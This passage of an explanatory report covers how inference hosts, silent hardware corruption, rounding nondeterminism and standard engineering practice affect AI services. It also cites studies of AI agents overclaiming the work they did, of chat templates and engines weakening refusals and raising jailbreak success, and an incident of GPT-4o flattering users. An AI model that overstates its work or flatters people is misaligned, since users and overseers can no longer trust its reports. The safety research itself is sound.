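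*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for fraud rather than faults. It tests resellers, which pass customers' requests on to models that other companies run and could save money by switching to a cheaper model. The test asks for obscure numerical facts, because a model often repeats the same wrong number and another model is less likely to give that number. It flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. If all 28 were honest, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 1.4 flags on average, so some of the seven probably do differ from the advertised model. The team prioritized a low false-alarm rate because a wrong accusation harms an honest company.

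Differences between hosts can also distort studies of how models behave. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents claim to have done more work than they did. One of its measures is the rate at which an agent missed a "needle". For the same DeepSeek model, this rate was 61% on Baidu's servers and 42% on Novita's, with 50 runs on each. If each run counts as one trial, the gap is about two standard errors, so it could still be partly chance. The study pools the two hosts and includes a warning that the result describes a mixture of hosts, not the model alone.

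### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Developers mostly use the chat format when they train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a wrong template can weaken the refusals. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of how models respond to unsafe requests, changed only the template for two Llama 2 models. The 7-billion-weight version fulfilled 14% of the requests with the correct template and 44% with an incorrect one. For the 70-billion-weight version, the figure rose from 12% to 28%. By comparison, a system prompt that emphasised safety reduced the smaller model's figure to 2%.

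Results can also depend on the engine. Pape and colleagues found that one model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around its refusals, varied by 8.9 points across engines. Durner reports gaps of 10 points or more in security evaluations of gpt-oss-20b, but he compared two chips as well as two engines, so either could be the cause.

There is less evidence on how the number of bits affects refusals. Gao's team changed the number of bits without measuring refusals, and Pape's team kept the number fixed. Quantization could affect refusals without changing ordinary answers much, since a borderline refusal may depend on a small difference in scores, but these experiments don't show how often that happens.

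Format can also affect safety during training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examines distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The researchers used the same harmless training examples each time and changed only the share written in the chat template. The more examples used the template, the more readily the trained model gave harmful answers, while its usefulness changed much less. If a developer introduced this weakness, comparing a host with the developer's own service would not reveal it, because both would be running the same weakened model.

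### Whose fault it is

Both Moonshot and vLLM contributed to Kimi K2's failures on vLLM. Moonshot had not listed a parameter that its template needed, and vLLM dropped the parameter without a warning. Moonshot's documentation gave the required format for labelling tool calls, but its own service rewrote incorrectly formatted labels before they reached the model, so its customers never had to follow the rule. Hosts that used only the published files did not get this repair.

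The developer carries much of the blame when a model is new and hosts have to guess at undocumented steps. Hosts bear more of it once the developer has published corrected files and a free test. By November 2025 five outside hosts had a perfect schema score on one version of Kimi K2, so the others could presumably have reached it too. In *Groq kimi k2 tool call issues*, a thread on one host's forum, a reply attributed some of the failures to "how the API processes tool calls", which was the host's own code.

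Under the working test, a mismatched template is an ordinary software fault, but deliberate quantization isn't. Customers may still object if a host quantizes a model without telling them. Gao's team audited nine companies and found that only two disclosed any optimization that could change a model's answers.

### What a comparison cannot settle

A black-box comparison, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, can show that two hosts differ but not why. Gao's team noticed that Perplexity's answers to the same prompt varied less than the reference answers did. A lower temperature would cause this even with the right weights, but extra training could too. Wu and colleagues say that text alone cannot show which component changed or whether the change was deliberate. To find the cause, someone with access to the host's system has to change one part at a time, as the vLLM engineer did.

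The comparison also doesn't show which side is right. Auditors usually treat the model developer's own service as correct, but a developer of the programming tool Kilocode complains in *Tool Calling Specification Violation on Moonshot API* that the official Kimi service rejects tool definitions that the standard allows. A host that accepted those definitions would be following the standard correctly, even though it differed from the reference.

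Some cheating can't be detected from a model's answers. Many companies charge for hidden reasoning, and *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that a company could overstate the number of reasoning tokens. The paper proposes that companies prove mathematically that they ran the promised calculation, which requires their cooperation. The main obstacle to such proofs has been the computing time they take. An earlier system, cited by Gao's team, took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a model with 68 million weights, less than a hundredth of the size of the smallest Llama model in their audit.

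## Measuring hardware corruption and numerical nondeterminism

Two hosts can load the same weights, prepare the text in the same way and still get different numbers from the same calculation. One host may have a defective chip that computes wrongly, or both may have working chips that add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. Either can change the answer without producing an error message.

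By the working test, hardware corruption is a fault because nobody meant the defective chip to return a wrong product. Numerical nondeterminism usually isn't a fault, since rounding is part of how the arithmetic is supposed to work. But harmless rounding differences make real faults much harder to find.

### Faulty processors in large fleets

In 2021 engineers at Google and Facebook reported that some processors keep running but make errors, although programmers generally assume that a processor either works or stops. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes "mercurial" cores at Google, a core being one of the calculating units in a processor. These cores had passed the manufacturer's tests but occasionally gave wrong results. Google saw a few of them per several thousand machines, though it isn't clear whether it was counting cores or whole processors.

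In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) tested hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines and found hundreds of defective processors. Both companies' figures suggest that about one machine in a thousand has a defective processor. Earlier studies had looked mainly at errors caused by radiation, and simulations of those errors had suggested a rate of about one in a million.

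Facebook's engineers traced files missing from a database to core 59 of one machine's processor. The program that decompressed the files first calculated each file's size and skipped any file with a size of zero. Core 59 calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. The program therefore skipped some files that were not empty. The machine's logs contained no errors. To find the faulty instruction, the engineers reduced 430,000 lines of low-level code to 60 that still reproduced the error.

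### How often a training run meets a faulty chip

Training a chatbot uses thousands of graphics chips (GPUs) for weeks, so even a very rare defect is likely to turn up. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that such an event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Google's estimate can't be turned into a rate per chip without the number of chips.

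Later reports from other runs give similar or higher rates. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Numerical errors and silent corruption caused 5.5% of the interruptions. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 corruption incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours (about 220 GPU-years).

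The average time between incidents in a large run is the GPU-hours per incident divided by the number of GPUs. The table shows this time for three incident rates. The rate for the 32,000-GPU job assumes eight GPUs per server.

| Rate taken from | GPU-hours per incident | 10,000 GPUs | 30,000 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3.5 million | 15 days | 4.9 days | 1.5 days |
| ByteDance | 1.9 million | 8.1 days | 2.7 days | 19 hours |
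| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 1.5 million | 6.3 days | 2.1 days | 15 hours |

Smaller runs have a fair chance of finishing without an incident. A run on 1,000 GPUs for 30 days uses 720,000 GPU-hours, and the expected number of incidents at ByteDance's rate is 0.37. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.37), or about 31%.

Some of the incidents behind these averages were clustered. Meta traced all 37 of the numerical and corruption interruptions in its 32,000-GPU job to seven machines, so a run may go weeks without an incident and then have several in quick succession. The three rates also measure different things. Meta's figures count only interruptions, so they exclude unnoticed corruption, and the 5.5% may include numerical errors with no hardware cause. ByteDance looked for corruption directly, and most of the incidents it found had not triggered the usual alarms in the training software.

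### What a defective GPU looks like to engineers

Hardware maintenance problems, such as worn-out chips, were a common cause of the severe incidents Microsoft counted. A GPU that corrupts data is harder to recognise because it seems to work normally. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 such GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared around a year afterwards. The chips' makers suspect that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

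In one case, a defective GPU sorted tokens into groups incorrectly, and the program crashed a few lines later because the groups had the wrong sizes, so the error message pointed to correct code. In another, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. The loss jumped in six of them, at different steps, and the other four looked normal. A software bug would usually have caused the jump at the same step in every run. Zheng and colleagues say engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspect the hardware.

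The errors depend on the data as well as the chip. Lei's team ran a small training program 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run failed. If the true rate were one in 50, an engineer would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. When the team repeated the faulty multiplication 920,000 times, they got three different wrong answers: a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity.

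Hardware corruption may damage a model without showing in the loss. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compares training on machines known to be defective with training on healthy ones. The loss stayed similar during pretraining, but the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machines. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which also used defective hardware, found that the harm depended strongly on how stable the training was.

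### Flipping bits on purpose

Researchers can't wait for a chip to fail in the right place, so they cause errors deliberately, a method called fault injection. They train a small model twice from the same checkpoint on the same data, but in the second run they flip some of the bits (the zeros and ones) in the intermediate results. Any difference between the two runs beyond ordinary rounding must come from the flipped bits.

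The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. Training commonly uses a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the number's scale) and seven for the fraction (its exact digits). This is what happens to the number 0.01 when a single bit flips:

| Bit flipped | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.0101 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.0139 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.02 |
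| Second-highest exponent bit | about 5 × 10⁻²² |
| Highest exponent bit | about 3 × 10³⁶ |

The first three errors would probably have no noticeable effect among billions of other numbers. The fourth replaces one small number with almost zero, which also does little harm, but the last can ruin the step.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared how corrupting each of the main parts of a language model affected its loss. In 1% of training steps, they flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers, and they recorded both the largest rise in loss and the rise that remained at the end. To judge whether a rise was real, they compared it with the differences between several runs without injected errors.

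The most lasting damage came from errors in the model's queries and keys. Attention, which relates tokens to one another, compares each token's query with other tokens' keys to decide how much weight each one gets. It then uses those weights to mix the tokens' values, which carry the content. Errors in the values caused large jumps in loss that faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys caused only small jumps, because the calculation that produces the weights limits their size, but the model kept learning from the wrong mixture. An alarm based on the loss would therefore tend to miss the errors that do the most lasting damage.

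That pattern applies to the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. In the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, the size of the numbers mattered much more than location. The adjustments are mostly tiny, so many of their exponent bits are zeros, and flipping one of those zeros to a one makes the number larger. Xia and colleagues reduced this risk by multiplying everything in the backward pass by 32,768 and dividing by the same factor before changing the weights. For example, flipping the fourth-lowest exponent bit of an adjustment of 1/32,768 would make it 256 times too large. After the multiplication, the adjustment is 1 and the same bit is already a one, so flipping it makes the number 256 times too small, which is much less harmful.

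In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in GPU multiplication instructions. They saw brief jumps in loss, lasting changes to the weights, and invalid values that spread through the calculation. When a detector flagged a suspicious update, repeating the latest training step effectively limited the harm in models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

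None of these experiments can show how often faults occur in the field, because the researchers choose the rate. To test their protection, Xia and colleagues injected 813 faults, an average of about one per training step, whereas ByteDance found one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. The researchers also choose the kind of error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that many earlier studies used hypothetical error patterns, and it simulates faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU to look for realistic ones. This makes the errors more believable but doesn't show how often real gates fail.

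Xia's team also assumed that each error happens once and does not persist, but all the incidents Lei's team found came from permanent defects that kept causing errors on the same GPUs. Injection is good evidence of what an error does to a model once it has happened, but engineers need field data to decide how much protection is worth paying for.

### Ways to catch a wrong result

The simplest check is to take a machine out of service and run calculations with known answers. Dixit and colleagues describe running such calculations during maintenance, at fixed intervals such as every 15 days, or in small tests alongside normal work. Such screening is slow and misses many defects. Lei and colleagues at ByteDance say the standard diagnostic programs catch about 70% of defective GPUs and can take more than eight hours to identify one. Zheng's team, also at ByteDance, found that artificial tests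 missed over 60%. The two teams studied different tests and GPUs, and neither can know how many defects remain undetected.

Another method is to do the calculation twice and compare the results. Repeating everything roughly doubles the computation, so engineers look for ways to reduce the extra work. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, and Lei's system compares the two versions with little overhead. Xia's method recalculates only the queries and keys. Repeating a calculation on the same chip works if the error is unpredictable, as it was on the GPUs Lei's team studied. It would have failed on Facebook's core 59, which returned the same wrong answer every time.

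A checksum tests a result without repeating the whole calculation. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. Suppose the chip multiplies these two:

| | First matrix | Second matrix | Correct product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| Bottom row | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The rows of the product add up to 41 and 93. Multiplying the first matrix by the row totals of the second, 11 and 15, gives the same numbers, because 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the chip had returned 23 instead of 22, the top row would add up to 42 and the check would fail. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic.

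Rounding at low precision makes the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so a strict check raises constant false alarms and a loose one misses real errors. Lei's system uses a feature of modern GPUs to compute its checksums at higher precision. When a result still looks suspicious, it repeats the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle, and reports a fault only if the repeat gives a different answer. The system slowed training by 0.86% on jobs with around 10,000 GPUs. Other checks later found only one incident that it had missed, though they could have missed some too.

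In a comparison by Xia's team, low-overhead alarms did little against small errors. The team injected faults that each corrupted only ten numbers in a model with the Llama 3.2 1B architecture.

| Protection | Extra time | Rise in final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.0172 |
| Alarm for jumps in loss | about 0% | 0.0172 |
| Alarm for infinite or invalid values | about 0% | 0.0172 |
| Checksums on attention | 7.65% | 0.0175 |
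| Check for unusual weight updates | 12.1% | 0.0108 |
| Xia and colleagues' method | 1.65% | about 0 |

The last row shows the researchers' own method, which they designed for the kind of fault they injected. Its overhead on a second model was 6.76%. The method repeats a flagged step with no new fault injected, which makes recovery easier than it would be on a GPU with a permanent defect.

### Why healthy chips disagree

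Comparing two runs can expose a defective chip only if healthy chips produce identical results. By default they often don't, because a computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and the same thing happens when it adds the other 4, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two fours first, it then rounds 1,230 + 8 to 1,240. The correct total is 1,238. Neither order is a mistake, and chips do the same thing in binary with more digits.

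*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which a GPU repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. It argues against the common explanation that a language model's answers vary because a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive.

The same request can give different results because the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together, changes. To use all its cores, a GPU splits long sums into pieces, and the best way to split them depends on how much work there is. A request that arrives at a quiet moment may have its sums split differently from the same request at a busy one. The server would give the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user cannot control what other people send.

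### One question, 1,000 times

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting that adds no deliberate randomness. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different versions, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The two continuations were presumably so close in probability that a rounding difference could reverse their order. Both are correct, but the answers diverged further from there.

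The remedy is to split sums the same way whatever the load. The usual method might split a sum of 1,000 numbers into four pieces of 250 under one load and two pieces of 500 under another. The researchers instead fixed the piece size at 256, so 1,000 numbers always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With this change and similar ones elsewhere, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Repeatable output was slower to produce. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, the engine vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests in its normal mode and 55 seconds in the first repeatable version. A better attention calculation reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than normal. The researchers attribute much of the gap to unoptimised code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on their work in another engine.

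Repeatable arithmetic can also help training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's responses and another calculates how to change the weights. If the two round differently, the model trains on responses that the second program would have generated with slightly different probabilities. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model without correcting for this, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the two programs matched exactly or when the researchers applied a standard correction for the difference. A company that already makes this correction may gain little from exact matching.

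### Reproducing bugs and comparing scores

An engineer investigating a bad answer usually starts by sending the same request again. If the answer changes, the cause could be a software bug, a defective chip or just that the request ran in a different batch. Anthropic's compiler defect was hard to trace partly because it appeared at some batch sizes and not others. Without repeatable arithmetic, the engineer can't tell whether a small numerical difference is a sign of a fault or just noise.

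Finding a defective GPU by repeating work takes far more computing when its errors are rarer. Zheng's team estimates that the search uses about 2.9% of the computing needed for a full training run if the GPU visibly disturbs 1% of training steps, but 2.9 times as much as the full run if it disturbs 0.01% of them.

ByteDance therefore made training repeatable by fixing the random choices, the GPU calculations and the order in which machines combine their results. This had no measurable effect on speed and reduced debugging time by 70%. When engineers suspect corruption, they split the cluster into two halves, give both the same data and compare short summaries of the results at several points. Because healthy machines now produce identical results, the first mismatch shows which group of machines to remove, and the engineers can find the individual GPU after training has resumed. Serving is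 harder to make repeatable than training because the company doesn't control which requests arrive together.

Rounding differences can also change test scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU model could produce significantly different answers. Reasoning models were affected most, because a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning. If rounding changes whether an answer is right on 30 of a test's 1,000 questions, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the score will typically move by five or six questions, or about half a percentage point, even though the model is the same. A half-point gain by a new version is then little evidence that it is better.

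Running the test several times on each version and averaging the scores reduces this noise. Repeatable arithmetic removes it from repeated runs of one version but not from comparisons between versions, because any change to the weights can also change which token the model picks when the top candidates are nearly tied. If a company tests in the repeatable mode but serves customers in the faster one, its tests will miss any fault that occurs only in the faster mode.

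## How much established software practice would prevent

Engineers have many ways to catch a fault before it does much harm, including tests, a second reviewer, staged releases and quick rollbacks. That suggests an argument about how much safer AI systems could become without any advance in AI research:

- A share of AI incidents, *s*, has an ordinary engineering cause.
- Known practices would catch a fraction, *c*, of those.
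- If companies adopted the practices, risk would therefore fall by *s* × *c*.

If 60% of incidents had ordinary causes and good practice caught half of those, the risk would fall by 30%. That estimate holds only if the prevented incidents do as much harm on average as the others and the companies aren't already using the practices. Most of the evidence about the share of incidents good practice would catch comes from systems that had nothing to do with AI.

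### Testing the code that handles errors

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined 198 randomly chosen failures in five widely used programs that store or process data across many machines. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost normal access.

In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a minor error and then handled it badly. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error handler, which is the code that runs when something goes wrong, contained a trivial mistake. Some handlers only wrote a line to a log, and one that a programmer had left unfinished, with a "TODO" note, took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, the handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the fault. Together these two groups make up the 58% that the paper's title refers to.

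Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 happened because the feature file was too long and the loading code did not handle the error. A test with an oversized file would have crashed the program every time. Such tests can be simple. Yuan's team found that a unit test could reproduce 77% of the failures it studied, and that 98% could be reproduced on no more than three machines.

The 58% figure comes from only 48 cases and has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so "most" in the title could be wrong. However, developers had already tested these programs thoroughly, so the 58% describes faults that their existing tests had missed.

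For AI systems, the kind of failure behind the 58% matters more than its margin of error. Of the 198 failures, 44 gave users an incorrect result, but only one of those was catastrophic. The 58% therefore describes crashes, frozen systems and lost data, and is almost no use for judging a fault that makes a chatbot's answers slightly worse.

The same study suggests that checking settings for errors would prevent only a small share of the failures. A configuration change helped to trigger 23% of the failures, but only 30% of those changes involved a wrong setting. The others were valid changes, often to switch on a rarely used feature, so a program that rejects invalid settings would have let them through.

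### Tests for machine learning

*The ML Test Score*, a paper by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, describes 28 checks for machine-learning systems, with seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for doing a check by hand and a full point for automating it. Its final score is the lowest of its four section totals, so a team with perfect data checks and no monitoring checks scores zero.

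The engineers interviewed 36 Google teams about the list. No check was used by more than 80% of the teams. During the interviews, one team discovered that a thousand-line file, which produced all its model's inputs, had no tests.

The check for training–serving skew was among the least common, although Breck and colleagues say that skew had caused production problems for many teams. They say the check was uncommon partly because it was difficult. Canary releases were much more common, mainly where a team's release software made them easy. One team without such software had tried a canary once and found it so painful that it never wanted to do another.

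The interviews show that there is room for improvement even at a company that values testing. They don't show how much the checks help, because nobody compared the number of incidents at high-scoring and low-scoring teams. A badly broken training program could also pass some of the suggested tests, such as training for a few steps and confirming that the loss falls. When OpenAI's researchers accidentally reversed their reward in 2019, the program successfully optimised the wrong quantity, so this test might not have caught the mistake.

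### Stopping a bad release automatically

Microsoft has published unusually detailed results on staged release. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that monitors updates as they spread through the company's Azure cloud and stops those that seem to cause trouble. Azure has more than 300 releases a day, so the main difficulty is working out which update caused a problem.

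When a machine develops a fault, Gandalf counts it against every update installed on that machine beforehand and in favour of any installed afterwards, since an update cannot cause an earlier fault. A fault within an hour of an update counts eight times as much as one that appears more than three days later. Gandalf then checks whether the fault is concentrated on updated machines, and ignores the connection if fewer than 80% of the affected machines had received the update. Finally, it estimates how many machines and customers the fault affects and decides whether the release should continue.

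In 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' software, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct. Its reported recall, the share of real problems it caught, was 100%. But this means only that no bad release caused a high-impact outage, so any smaller faults that slipped through don't count.

For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. The paper reports a recall of 99.8%, but 37 correct alarms and two misses give a recall of 94.9%. The higher figure is probably the share of approved releases that turned out to be sound.

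This is still a very good record. Gandalf also cut the time a full release takes by more than half, because engineers no longer had to exchange e-mails about every suspicious fault. Automation can therefore ease the conflict between releasing in stages and patching quickly. One team insisted that an alarm was unrelated to its update and asked to go ahead. When Gandalf raised the same alarm at the next stage, the team looked again and found the fault in its own code.

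The results come from the engineers who built Gandalf and do not include outage rates before and after its introduction. Gandalf needs failures it can count, such as crashes, restarts and failed requests. One of its two misses happened because the faulty software reported only a generic timeout. When a chatbot gives a worse answer, there is no error to count. Gandalf's slower analysis covers 30 days, which is too short to connect Microsoft's Outlook failure of November 2026 with a change the company began installing in July.

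### How many requests a canary needs

A canary release compares requests handled by the new version with requests handled by the old one. Suppose the old version fails on a proportion *p* of requests, and engineers want to detect a rise of *d*. A common rule of thumb for the number of requests needed in each group is

*n* = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

If the failure rate is 5% and rises by 0.4 points, groups of 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.004², or 47,500, give about an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard error of the difference between groups of that size is about 0.14 points. Engineers who raise the alarm at two standard errors, or 0.28 points, will usually catch a true rise of 0.4.

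A fault like Anthropic's August 2025 misrouting could cause a rise of this size. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, so if it made half of those fail, the model's failure rate would rise by about 0.4 percentage points.

The table assumes a service that handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the canary.

| Rise from a 5% failure rate | Requests needed in each group | Time for the canary to collect them |
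|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,900 | 5 hours |
| 1 point | 7,600 | 18 hours |
| 0.4 points | 47,500 | 5 days |
| 0.1 points | 760,000 | 76 days |

Waiting does little harm to users. During those five days the canary would cause about 190 extra failures, while a full release would cause about 4,000 a day. But a company that changes its software daily would have several overlapping canaries and would struggle to tell which change had caused the rise in failures. A bigger canary collects requests faster but exposes more people to obvious faults.

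The calculation also assumes that somebody knows whether each answer failed. If only one user in a hundred rates an answer, the canary needs 4.75 million requests, which would take more than a year. A second model could grade every answer, but it would make mistakes. If it fails 10% of good answers and passes 20% of bad ones, the regression raises the measured failure rate only from 13.5% to about 13.8%. The canary then needs about 238,000 requests, five times as many as with perfect grading.

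Requests from one conversation tend to fail together, as they did when Anthropic's router kept sending people to the same wrong server. Fifty messages from one conversation may therefore provide little more information than one message.

### When every check misses the same fault

If three checks each catch 60% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 6.4% of faults get past all three. If all three catch the same 60%, the other 40% get through. The true figure is usually somewhere in between. A spring 2026 bug that made Anthropic's Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning shows how much checks can overlap in what they miss. The bug arose where three components interacted, and all the company's reviews and tests missed it, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been left idle.

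Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to its automated reviewer again. With access to all the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The company has since begun giving its reviewer more of the surrounding code.

This result is encouraging, but it concerns one bug that engineers already knew about. The company did not say how many attempts each model made, or how many harmless changes Opus 4.7 would have flagged. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of serious bugs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless changes, and one change in 200 contains a serious bug. In 10,000 changes, it would flag 45 serious bugs and about 500 harmless changes, so fewer than one warning in ten would be correct. After a month of mostly false warnings, engineers might start to skim them.

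Anthropic also promised to have more of its staff use the exact version customers get. For any change that might make the model less capable, it said it would run more evaluations, release gradually and allow a "soak period" of limited use before everyone gets the change. Using the public version should help, because an unrelated internal experiment had made the bug harder to reproduce. The soak period will help if it lasts long enough and includes enough people who return to old sessions.

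### Practices matched to cases

| Case | Practice | Would it probably have worked? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Whole-system test with the new flight path | Yes | Simulations after the accident reproduced the failure |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Test of both programs together | Yes | A known thruster firing would have come out wrong by a factor of 4.45 |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Second person checks the installation | Yes | One server still had the old code |
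| Knight Capital, 2012 | Rollback | No | Knight tried it and spread the fault to seven more servers |
| OpenAI's reversed reward, 2019 | Reading samples during training | Yes | The model soon wrote nothing but explicit text |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Staged release | Yes, for most machines | The first group would have crashed quickly |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Staged release of the code | No | Google did this, but the faulty part did not run until later |
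| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Test with blank fields | Yes | The code crashed whenever it met them |
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | Trial with a small group of users | No | OpenAI did this, and the users liked the model |
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | Test that inspects the full text the model receives | Probably | The retired lines would have appeared in it |
| Anthropic's misrouting, August 2025 | Canary release | Probably not | The fault affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first |
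| Anthropic's compiler defect, August 2025 | Small unit test | Doubtful | The defect depended on batch size and neighbouring operations |
| Claude Code's discarded reasoning, 2026 | Review, tests and staff use | No | Anthropic had all of them |
| Claude Code's discarded reasoning, 2026 | Test that resumes an idle session | Probably | The program would have deleted reasoning on every turn |
| Intrusions during Irregular's tests, 2026 | Connection test from every machine in the exercise | Partly | It might miss a route that needed a password found during the task |

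Several of the practices marked "yes" or "probably" are very specific, such as a test with blank fields or a test that resumes an idle session. They are easy to name after an accident, but beforehand Google's engineers would have had to think of blank fields among thousands of other possible inputs. General practices that a company could have adopted without such foresight have a more mixed record, and in some cases the company was already using them.

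### What "they should have" leaves out

John Allspaw, an engineer who works on running large websites, objected to this kind of reasoning after the SEC published its findings on Knight Capital. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, published on Kitchen Soap, he argues that engineers should not read the SEC's order as a postmortem. The order lists what Knight did not do, such as checking the installation. Allspaw says that statements like "they should have" and "they failed to" describe events that never took place, so they cannot explain what happened.

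Allspaw thinks an explanation has to show why people's actions made sense to them at the time. He would ask what made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code, whether staff had seen the "Power Peg disabled" e-mails before, and why they thought removing the new code would help. The SEC's order doesn't cover any of this. A firm that knows only that nobody checked the eighth server may add a checklist. But if the installation tool reported success when a copy had failed, a second person reading the same report would have been misled too.

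He also warns that the size of a loss affects how people judge the decisions behind it, and asks whether anyone would call Knight's controls unreasonable if Knight had lost only $1,000. The rule required "reasonably designed" controls, and he suspects that in practice this means controls that have not yet failed.

People also often skip procedures without an accident. Suppose a firm makes 100,000 releases, ten go badly wrong, and nobody double-checked nine of those ten. If staff skip the double-check on 85% of all releases, skipping it raises the risk by a factor of only about 1.6. If they skip it on 10%, the factor is 81. The accident report would look the same in both cases, so investigators would also need to know how often staff skipped the check on successful releases.

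A commenter, JC, disagreed with Allspaw. The SEC had adopted its rule requiring independent limits at the point where orders leave for the market in 2010, two years before the accident, so JC did not think it was hindsight to fault Knight for lacking them. Allspaw replied that the rule was far from exact, since ten trading firms would give ten different answers about what limits are "appropriate". He added that rules were a distraction for anyone trying to explain the accident.

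JC's point is stronger for prevention. Anyone who recommends a safeguard is claiming that it would change the outcome, and Allspaw himself says that a postmortem should produce recommendations. His objection is best read as advice to find out why people acted as they did before deciding what to change. The objection also favours safeguards that don't depend on people noticing something. An automatic limit on Knight's positions, for example, would have stopped the trading whatever the technician believed about the eighth server.

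A rule drawn from past failures depends much less on hindsight if it also finds unknown bugs in other software. Yuan's team turned the trivial mistakes behind past failures into three simple rules and wrote a program that searches code for violations. It found 121 new bugs and 379 questionable practices in nine systems, along with 115 false alarms. The team reported 171 of the findings to the developers, who had confirmed or fixed 143 by the time of publication.

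### A rough estimate

Chen and colleagues' breakdown of severe incidents at Microsoft by cause provides figures for *s*. Yuan and colleagues provide two for *c*. They found that simple testing would have exposed 58% of catastrophic failures, and that their search program alone would have prevented 33% of those in the four systems it could read.

| Assumption | Share of incidents, *s* | Fraction caught, *c* | Incidents prevented |
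|---|---|---|---|
| The search program catches code bugs only | 21.5% | 33% | 7% |
| Simple tests catch faults in code and configuration | 46.0% | 58% | 27% |
| Simple tests work on every cause within Microsoft's control | 85.9% | 58% | 50% |

The top estimate is too high, because infrastructure problems were the largest category and many came from worn-out hardware. Testing code does not prevent that, though spare machines and regular screening can limit the damage. The most reasonable guess seems to be that established practice would prevent about a quarter of severe incidents in a service like Microsoft's. But that guess combines a share from one company's AI services with a catch rate from other organizations' databases, so the true figure could easily be half or double that.

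Microsoft's newer count suggests that tests could prevent a smaller share of incidents. About 65 of its 156 incidents were timeouts or exhausted resources, which more chips might prevent but more tests might not. If tests caught none of these and 58% of the other 91, they would prevent about 34% of all the incidents.

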